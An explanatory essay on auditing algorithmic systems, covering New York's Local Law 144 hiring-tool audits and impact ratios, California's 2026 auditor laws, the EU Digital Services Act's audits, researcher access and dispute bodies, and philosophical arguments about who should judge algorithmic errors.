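Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit's results on its website. The summary gives the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The employer can keep the rest of the audit private.

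### The impact ratio

The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates ratios by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

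US federal guidelines treat a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a standard known as the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.58 for white applicants. An employer with that result could keep using the tool under Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's official guidance, confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad audit result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

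For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio for women is 1.00, which indicates parity, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 scorers would interview no women.

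### What the ratio doesn't measure

Unlike Amsterdam's measures, which required somebody to decide which flags had been wrong, the impact ratio requires no reference label, because the auditor never asks whether a rejected applicant deserved to go forward. Biased labels therefore can't distort the result, but the audit also doesn't count errors.

If a badly worded question made a tool reject half the qualified applicants in every group, all the impact ratios could still be 1.00. A low ratio also doesn't prove that the tool misjudged anyone. A comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". That is a fair objection to treating the ratio as proof of bias, but a ratio of 0.58 still gives an employer good reason to check whether the tool predicts who will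 do the job well.

The required calculations leave out disability and age. If a timed computer game gave low scores to everyone with a hand tremor, the ratios for race and sex would barely change. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic coverage and data reliability among the issues lawmakers should address. They work for Eticas, a firm that built software for these audits.

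Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, Native Americans are 41 of about 2,600 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. People who didn't state their race or sex are also left out, because the city forbids auditors to guess it.

The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. The law doesn't cover tools that search collections of CVs or invite people to apply, so people those tools pass over won't appear in any audit. A blind person who gives up on an inaccessible application form seems to be left out too, because the rules define a candidate as someone who has submitted the necessary information in the required format.

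An applicant who wants to challenge a rejection learns little from a group average. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that the applicant needs to know which factors led to the rejection, and proposes a method for auditing individual decisions.

### Fair on average, but not job by job

A tool can have good impact ratios overall and still put one group at a serious disadvantage in particular jobs. Suppose two employers use the same vendor, and an auditor combines their data:

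| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

The combined ratio is comfortably above 0.8, although the analyst job falls well below it.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real data from pymetrics, a company whose tools screen applicants with online games that measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model by comparing the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role with those of random people from its database. The model recommends some applicants, and employers typically reject the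 rest.

The researchers, from Stanford and two other universities, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90. In a pooled analysis published earlier, researchers from pymetrics also found no impact ratio below the federal threshold.

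Bommasani and colleagues then applied the federal standard to each position separately. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Adverse impact on Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematical positions (8 of 48) than in sales positions (2 of 64).

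Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. The researchers corrected for this, and without the correction the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6%. Missing data is a bigger weakness, since about 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. The researchers therefore expect that they underestimated the harm. They probably did underestimate the number of people affected, but it's less certain that they underestimated the share of positions, because the positions they couldn't test may have been better or worse than the rest.

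The study also doesn't show that these models passed a Local Law 144 audit, because the data comes from before the city began enforcement. But an auditor could follow the city's rules exactly and still miss the same problem, because DCWP's guidance lets companies rely on data combined from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for different types of position.

An earlier audit that pymetrics had paid for did not reveal the problem either. Outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Even if the company did this with every model, later job applicants may have differed from the people in the training data.

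The researchers also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions that used pymetrics were recommended for none of them, a higher share than if the decisions for each position had been independent. An audit of one employer can't detect this pattern. The researchers couldn't determine whether these applicants would have done the jobs well, so the finding doesn't establish that the rejections were mistakes.

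### Who complies

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the first six months. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the reports they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the company may not hire in New York or may give its software too little weight for the law to apply. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders usually can't check that decision. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that a Cornell study gave this discretion as one reason for low compliance.

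Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them, since rejected applicants could use the ratios in a discrimination case. The fine for not complying is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. If the city found out, a company that had used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than $500,000.

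The city has been bad at detecting violations. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while DCWP had found one. The violations are unproven, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference.

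Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### What applicants can do

At least ten business days before using an automated tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employment section of a website is enough. Applicants can ask what data the tool collects and where that data comes from. They can also request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

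DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three grounds for a complaint: the employer didn't have the tool audited, didn't post the results or didn't give notice. An applicant who thinks the tool judged her wrongly can't complain to DCWP on that basis. The department refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and the law doesn't stop applicants from suing. But if a tool rejected a good candidate for a reason unrelated to discrimination, Local Law 144 gives her no way to have the decision reviewed.

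DCWP asks people who complain to identify the tool, which is difficult if the employer never disclosed it. Failure to disclose is itself one of the violations people are supposed to report. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says job applicants are often unaware that AI has screened them. A city that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers that disclose least.

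Advocacy groups speaking for applicants commented on the draft rules, so they had some chance to influence the standard. But applicants have no role in the audits themselves. They don't choose the auditor or the questions, and nobody has to ask them whether the test made sense.

### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws in 2026 that deal with auditors more directly. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and the Secretary of State added AB 1405 to the year's statutes.

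California's AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Auditors must disclose the standards they use and can't audit their own work. Anyone who worked for the company on the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before conducting that audit. New York has no waiting period for former employees who weren't involved with the tool.

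California's law explicitly allows the audited company to pay its auditor a reasonable fee. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's access, which would help outsiders who saw it judge how far to trust it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, but a person harmed by the audited system may have no way of knowing that the audit was poor.

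SB 813 creates a state designation for organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until January 2028 to develop the criteria. No company has to hire a designated organisation, but a company that is assessed may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The state must consult, "as appropriate", groups from a list that includes consumer, labour and civil society organisations. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but they don't have to include people affected by AI systems. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

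Neither law requires a company to have an audit. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects such requirements to follow and 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Testing without permission

Researchers can also test hiring systems without the employer's help. In one large study, economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big US companies. They estimated that applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in about 7% of the jobs. Such a study can't usually show whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for the discrimination.

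Testing job websites with fake profiles carried an additional legal risk, because the sites' terms of service often forbid such profiles. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization", and researchers feared that prosecutors might apply this to anyone who broke a site's terms. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the federal government on behalf of several researchers. Two of them, the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers to test whether hiring sites discriminated by race or sex.

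In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The plaintiffs' planned research therefore didn't violate the act, and the judge dismissed the case as moot. He didn't decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research, so Congress could still try to prohibit it.

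The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A website's owner can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but didn't decide whether a written policy can limit someone's authorisation or only a technical barrier can. In 2022 the Department of Justice said that creating fictional accounts on hiring websites wasn't enough by itself to justify federal charges. That policy reduces the risk of prosecution, though a later administration could withdraw it.

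Wilson and Mislove later worked on the audit that pymetrics paid for, which covered seven models. They needed no such legal protection because the company had invited them. Bommasani and colleagues also depended on the company's consent, but their agreement did not let it edit or veto the results. They worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

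## The EU's Digital Services Act: judging powers split among several groups

Unlike New York's hiring law, the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. It also makes those platforms pay for yearly audits and lets users challenge individual decisions.

The strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. The Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so Reddit's should begin around the end of the year.

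### Who can judge what

The Act's text, which the Council of the EU published in 2022, divides the work like this:

| | Who qualifies | What they can see | What standard they apply | What their finding compels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors (Article 37) | Independent organisations with relevant expertise | All relevant data and premises | The platform's duties under the Act, and codes of conduct it has joined | A written response within a month, unless the opinion is fully positive |
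| Vetted researchers (Article 40) | People at research organisations, independent of commercial interests | Data that a regulator approves for one project | Their own, but only for research on "systemic risks" | Nothing directly |
| Users (Article 20) | People whose posts or accounts the platform restricted, or who reported a post | The platform's reasons | The law or the platform's rules | A review that software can't do alone, and a reversal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
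| Dispute bodies (Article 21) | Independent bodies that a national regulator has certified | What the user and the platform send | The law or the platform's rules | Nothing binding, but the platform must take part in good faith |
| Trusted flaggers (Article 22) | Independent organisations with expertise in illegal content | Nothing extra | The law | A prompt decision, ahead of other people's reports |

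Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as free expression and non-discrimination. A researcher could ask for data on whether a classifier wrongly removes one minority's posts. The request goes through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

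A separate rule covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers at non-profit organisations can use it too, and the regulator doesn't have to vet them first.

Trusted flaggers report only illegal posts that are still up, so they can't help someone whose post the platform wrongly removed. Critics worry that giving their reports priority threatens free expression, but the platform still decides each case, and a regulator can withdraw a careless flagger's status. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the trusted flagger system and took comments until July 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

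### How auditors test algorithms

The platform hires its own auditor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited company "has contracted". The EU's safeguards are stricter than New York's, though. An auditor can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result. Platforms also have to publish a version of the report, which the European Commission intended as a basis for public scrutiny.

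In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers found little consistency in how the auditors had checked the same rules about algorithms.

One rule bans advertising based on profiling (the automated analysis of someone's personal data) when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY interpreted this as going by the user's stated age, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that the system sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but the published report includes no method or accuracy figure. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect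 minors, because the Commission was already investigating it.

Another rule gives users some control over what a platform recommends to them. EY checked that Facebook and Instagram had a setting for this and that people could easily find it. KPMG considered whether TikTok's settings had changed the recommendations throughout the audit period, but said it couldn't get enough evidence to tell.

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar gaps. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish whether platforms typically do better with less demanding auditors. Solarova and colleagues also saw only the public versions, and the confidential ones may describe better tests. They didn't examine how the auditors had checked content removal. Later audits may have improved, and the second round covered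 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

Their more general criticism is persuasive. The auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, which work best when a system does what its paperwork describes. An earlier study they cite found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the explanation for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's explanations would have no reason to doubt them.

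### Testing TikTok from outside

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested the advertising rule by tracking what TikTok showed to pairs of fake accounts, which they ran through German internet connections in December 2025. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. (The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because their software couldn't label those videos reliably.) Each account spent a day searching for and liking videos on its topic. Then, for an hour a day over ten days, it watched the recommended videos that matched its interest and skipped the rest.

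An AI model sorted the 7,095 videos that appeared and found advertising in 1,346 of them. Some were formal ads, which advertisers pay TikTok to show. The others promoted a brand without any payment to TikTok, as when a company pays an influencer to recommend its make-up. Most of the creators hadn't labelled these videos as advertising. Two of the researchers checked 113 of the model's labels by hand, and each agreed with the model about the type of advertising in roughly 90% of cases.

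| | Formal ads that matched the user's interest | Other promotional videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 4 of 28 (14%) | 217 of 237 (92%) |
| Adults | 109 of 515 (21%) | 450 of 566 (80%) |

The Act counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. The researchers concluded that TikTok was complying under that definition. They think the definition should cover anything with a commercial purpose, in which case the same feeds would contain many violations.

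Both conclusions need some caution. The finding of compliance rests on 28 formal ads, and three of the seven shown to the minor interested in gaming did match. The 92% may also be unsurprising, because an account that likes only beauty videos will get more beauty videos, and some of those will be promotional. The researchers compared each account's promotional videos with those of accounts that had other interests, which shows that the feed was personalised but not that TikTok treated promotional videos differently from ordinary ones. Still, the mechanism hardly matters if the aim is to protect minors from commercial messages tailored to them.

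Fake accounts break TikTok's terms of service, but the researchers argue that Article 40's rule on publicly visible data permits using them to research systemic risks. That would be much better protection than American researchers have, but Article 40 doesn't mention fake accounts, so a court might disagree.

### How often platforms lose disputes

Platforms handle most challenges to their moderation decisions internally. According to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

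Outside dispute bodies handle far fewer. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to Stieffatre, a journalist at Agence Europe. One of these bodies gives more detail in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
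|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 |

The Centre therefore overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Users' success rate would be 88% if defaults were included, but a default doesn't show that the platform was wrong. Among the reviewed cases, the Centre overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post, 63% of decisions to leave one up and 35% of account suspensions.

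None of these is an error rate for the platform, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 500 of the removals are wrong. If 20% of the wronged users bring a dispute and 1% of the others do, the dispute body will see 100 wrong removals and 95 correct ones. It would overturn 51% of these, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. Platforms also failed to supply the post in about two-thirds of the removal cases, and nobody outside the platforms can tell whether those removals would have been overturned at the same rate.

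RTÉ (2025) reports that platforms pay the Centre a fee for each case and users pay nothing. The Act bars dispute bodies from tying their members' pay to the outcome. But the Centre earns more when more people bring disputes, so it has some reason to want users to find disputes worthwhile. Auditors have the opposite incentive, because the platform decides whether to hire them again.

Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a remedy. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 cases in which the Centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up. It ruled for the groups in 68% of these cases, but knows of only "a handful" of decisions that the platforms carried out.

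### One wrongly removed post

Suppose a gay man posts a joke containing a reclaimed slur. The platform's policy allows this, but a classifier removes the post anyway. He can challenge the removal in four steps:

1. The platform tells him which rule he supposedly broke and whether it used software to find the post or to make the decision. It also sends its reasons to a public database that the Commission manages.
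2. He complains to the platform, which he can do for at least six months. A reviewer looks at the post and rejects the complaint.
3. He goes to a dispute body, which gets the post from the platform and finds that the policy allowed it. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision.
4. The platform restores the post, though it could have refused.

He has won, but the classifier is the same as before and may remove the same joke tomorrow.

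His case is counted in the platform's public reports, which must include how many complaints it received, how many decisions it reversed and what share of dispute bodies' decisions it implemented. The reports must also give some indication of how accurate the platform's automated tools are. The auditor checks whether the platform has met these duties. But these articles don't require the platform to trace a reversed decision to the classifier that caused it, or to show the auditor the case. Article 24 requires platforms to send their original decisions to the Commission's database but doesn't mention later reversals.

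Suppose the classifier made the same mistake on 1,000 posts, 50 of the affected users complained, and the platform restored 15 posts. The other 985 would stay down, and nobody would notice 15 reversals among millions.

A determined auditor could still find the pattern. Auditors can ask for all relevant data, and the platform must assess every year how its moderation affects rights such as non-discrimination. An auditor could sort the reversed removals by classifier and language, then ask gay users to judge a sample of similar posts that stayed down. The Act allows this but doesn't require auditors to consult anyone. If they do consult third parties, the audit report has to list them.

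The man would be worse off if the policy banned the slur no matter who used it. The removal would then be correct by the reviewer's standard and probably by the dispute body's too, because the Appeals Centre asks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies. It also refers to human rights, which might occasionally justify an exception. This limit affects nearly everyone, because the company being judged almost always wrote the standard. According to the Commission's figures, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal.

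### Researcher access and the fine against X

Researchers have a legal right to data, but platforms don't always provide it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. It accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The remedies include giving researchers access to data, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry them out. If X uses all of that time, researchers will have waited more than a year after the fine for access the law already required.

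The fine is still in dispute. The US government has announced it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn it, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Researchers seem to have mixed views of Article 40. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, and describes the access as helpful but "not a perfect solution".

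### No right to audit for communities

None of these articles gives an affected community a collective right to audit a platform. Its members can complain individually or authorise a non-profit to complain for them, and platforms must give priority to the non-profit's complaints. A community organisation could apply to become a trusted flagger. It could also use the rule on publicly visible data if it met the conditions on independence, funding and data security. That would help it find abuse that a platform had left up, but not wrongful removals, because removed posts are no longer public. To study wrongful removals, it would need a vetted researcher willing to take up its question.

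Consumer organisations can enforce the Act through collective actions, but Peers notes that courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking it.

Some organisations have used individual disputes to run something close to a community audit. The Slovak online safety association digiQ was one of the three groups with more than 1,000 reviewed cases. It submitted posts attacking Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants and religious minorities. Most were in Slovak, and had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Because digiQ chose the posts, this rate doesn't measure how often the filters miss Slovak hate speech, but it is good evidence that they miss some clear violations.

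The Centre rules only on the post in dispute and makes no general observations about a platform's policy. In March 2026, however, the Commission and a board of national regulators asked it for evidence about systemic risks, and it sent them examples from all three groups. Regulators can therefore learn of a pattern in individual cases, although in this instance they did so by requesting the evidence.

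There are good reasons not to give every community group an auditor's access. To check for wrongful removals, a group would have to read removed posts, some of them private or illegal, and might learn which users were gay or Muslim. Detailed knowledge of a filter also helps people evade it, and someone who wanted that knowledge could set up an organisation claiming to speak for a community. Regulators would have to vet all the applicants, many of whom couldn't store the data securely or analyse it. Under Article 40, regulators deal with the same problems by approving researchers one project at a time.

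These are reasons to put conditions on access, but not to stop communities from helping to choose the questions. Uber drivers and their organisation helped choose what to study, while researchers analysed pseudonymised records. A regulator could similarly let a community group propose a question for a vetted researcher to investigate. The group's members could judge a sample of posts with the names removed, without learning how the filter works. Funding this work is the harder problem, because the Act makes platforms pay for audits and disputes but sets aside no money for community groups to do research.

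*User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (Hacohen, 2023) gives a reason to involve users even when outside auditors have legal access. The auditors get their information from the platform they are checking, so they need an independent way to test it. Users who kept copies of their removed posts could provide one by showing whether the platform applied its removal policy as it claimed.

### Changes in 2026

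The EU doesn't appear to have amended any of these powers in 2026. A Commission report on how the Act fits with other EU laws said no amendments were under consideration, according to CADE Project's *The Commission published a report assessing the Digital Services Act's interaction*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to the EU's digital rules, covers data sharing, data protection and cybersecurity, and a companion package covers AI. The Jacques Delors Centre doesn't list the Digital Services Act among the laws the two packages would change.

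The Commission is reviewing the combined effect of its digital laws, and the Jacques Delors Centre expects the result in early 2027. The public consultation closed in March 2026, and the results may lead to policy adjustments, according to data.europa.eu. Meanwhile, platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards that could reduce the number of default decisions. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate it by November 2027, including its complaint and dispute rules.

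## Arguments for giving either side authority

The Digital Services Act gives auditors and vetted researchers access that it denies to community groups. Whether that is a mistake depends on what entitles anyone to judge an algorithm's errors. People who want communities to have more say usually cite what members know or stand to lose, while people who prefer outside auditors usually cite the auditors' independence. None of these arguments justifies letting one side set the standard, find the errors and choose the remedy.

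### What people learn from living with a system

Standpoint theory is the best-known philosophical argument for taking disadvantaged people's knowledge seriously. Sandra Harding, in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), starts from the idea that people's daily activities limit what they can easily know. People who run an institution can ignore how it treats those beneath them, but the people beneath them have to understand both their own lives and the rules that others made. Research that starts from their lives will therefore tend to raise questions that the people in charge overlook.

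Harding's claim is about where research should start. She doesn't think belonging to a group makes someone's beliefs true, or that outsiders can't do good research on that group. Everyone has a perspective, but a group achieves a standpoint only by working out together how its situation came about. A Shipt worker whose pay fell had a perspective, and workers came closer to a standpoint when they compared screenshots and asked how the company's formula was treating them as a group.

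Donna Haraway is similarly cautious in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She rejects the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere, and argues that people are more reliable when they admit where they are looking from. But she warns against romanticising the views of the less powerful, and says seeing from below is "neither easily learned nor unproblematic".

Standpoint theory is therefore a good reason to let communities help choose what an audit tests, but a much weaker reason to treat any one member's label as correct, especially since members of the same group often disagree. It is also hard to tell when a group has achieved a standpoint. If the test is whether members reach the conclusions that a theorist expects, the theory can never be proved wrong. A better test is whether starting from their experience leads to findings that other people can check, as it did at Shipt.

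### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) describes what is probably the most discussed example of experts ignoring local knowledge. In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the sale of sheep and expected the problem to pass within weeks. But scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't easily absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soils, where the grass that sheep ate continued to take up caesium. Some farms were still under restrictions 25 years later.

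The scientists made their error about soil chemistry on their own, in their own subject, but the farmers' knowledge mattered for other decisions. Scientists tried spreading a clay mineral on the ground to absorb the caesium, and kept sheep in fenced plots to measure the effect. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills wouldn't thrive in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the less contaminated valley grass, though farmers knew they would need that grass later in the year.

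Harry Collins and Robert Evans agree in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that the scientists should have listened to the farmers, but they reject the term "lay expertise". They argue that the farmers were experts without certificates, because they had spent years working with sheep on those hills. Other members of the public, who lacked this experience, had no similar claim.

On this view, being affected by a decision doesn't make someone an expert on it. Suppose a London investor owned a Cumbrian farm but had never visited it. The restrictions might cost the investor more than they cost the hired shepherd, but only the shepherd would know how sheep behave in pens. Likewise, a woman whose benefits have stopped has a great deal at stake but may not know why they stopped. A welfare adviser who has handled 500 such cases has much less at stake but probably knows more about the system's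 usual mistakes.

Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans take the question as given. People can identify the experts on a question only after someone has chosen it, and that choice isn't technical. This reply is strong in cases like Amsterdam's, where an expert on measuring bias had no special authority over whether the city should profile claimants at all. Once people agree on a question, though, Collins and Evans give good advice about whom to ask.

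### Who is affected enough to decide

One argument for giving affected communities authority is that they have a stake in the outcome. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Philosophers now call this the all-affected principle. If it is right, claimants deserve a say in a welfare algorithm even if an auditor understands it far better than they do.

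In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin showed that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision is circular. Suppose a forum is deciding what its filter should remove. Removing slurs would affect the people who write them and the people they target, while removing links to shops would affect small businesses. The forum therefore can't list the affected people until it has decided, but it needs the list to know who should decide.

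Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. On most questions that means nearly everybody, so the principle doesn't help identify a particular community. As a fallback, he considers limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

The circularity of the all-affected principle is less of a problem when the options are already narrow. If a company is choosing between a toxicity threshold of 0.7 and one of 0.8, it can identify the comments that score between the two, the people who wrote them, and the people they target. But whoever reduced the choice to those two thresholds has already made the more important decision. The writers and the targets are also likely to want different thresholds, and the principle doesn't determine whose interests should prevail.

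One response is to give people power in proportion to their stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). Suppose a city is considering a stricter check on welfare applications that would cost 1,000 honest claimants €5,000 each in delayed payments and debt, and save 500,000 taxpayers €12 each.

| How the city counts votes | Claimants' share of the vote | Result |
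|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 0.2% | Stricter check |
| In proportion to the money at stake | 45% | Stricter check |
| The same, but a euro counts double for claimants | 62.5% | No stricter check |

Proportional voting gives the claimants far more influence, but the result depends on an estimate of how much a euro matters to a poor person compared with a richer one. Whoever makes that estimate may in effect decide the question.

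Having a stake in a decision is also not evidence about the facts. A claimant who is hiding a job has as much at stake in the payroll check as an honest one. The argument from stake therefore supports giving affected communities a say over the standard and the remedy, but not over whether a particular record is accurate.

### Independence from the company and from the dispute

Ideally, an outside auditor neither built the system nor is harmed by it, and so has no reason to misreport what it does. In practice, as in New York and under the Digital Services Act, the company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence from older kinds of inspection on how much this matters. Car owners who could choose their inspectors picked lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely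 to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before.

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the plants they audited. The researchers also assigned these auditors to plants at random and had other people recheck some of the readings, so the trial shows that the combined changes worked, but not that changing who pays would have been enough.

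Independence also has a drawback, because an auditor who has spent years with one company understands its systems better. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether forcing companies to change auditors helps.

Even an accurate audit may change nothing. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people connected with algorithmic auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Of the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the organisation didn't make. Asked about unmet needs, 28 of 43 said they lacked a commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time. Some of the rejected recommendations may have been bad, and the 80% includes auditors whose advice an organisation ignored only once. But Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed, Ojewale, Vecchione and Raji (2024) compared audits by regulators, journalists,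 academics, consultants and others, and similarly found that only some led to accountability.

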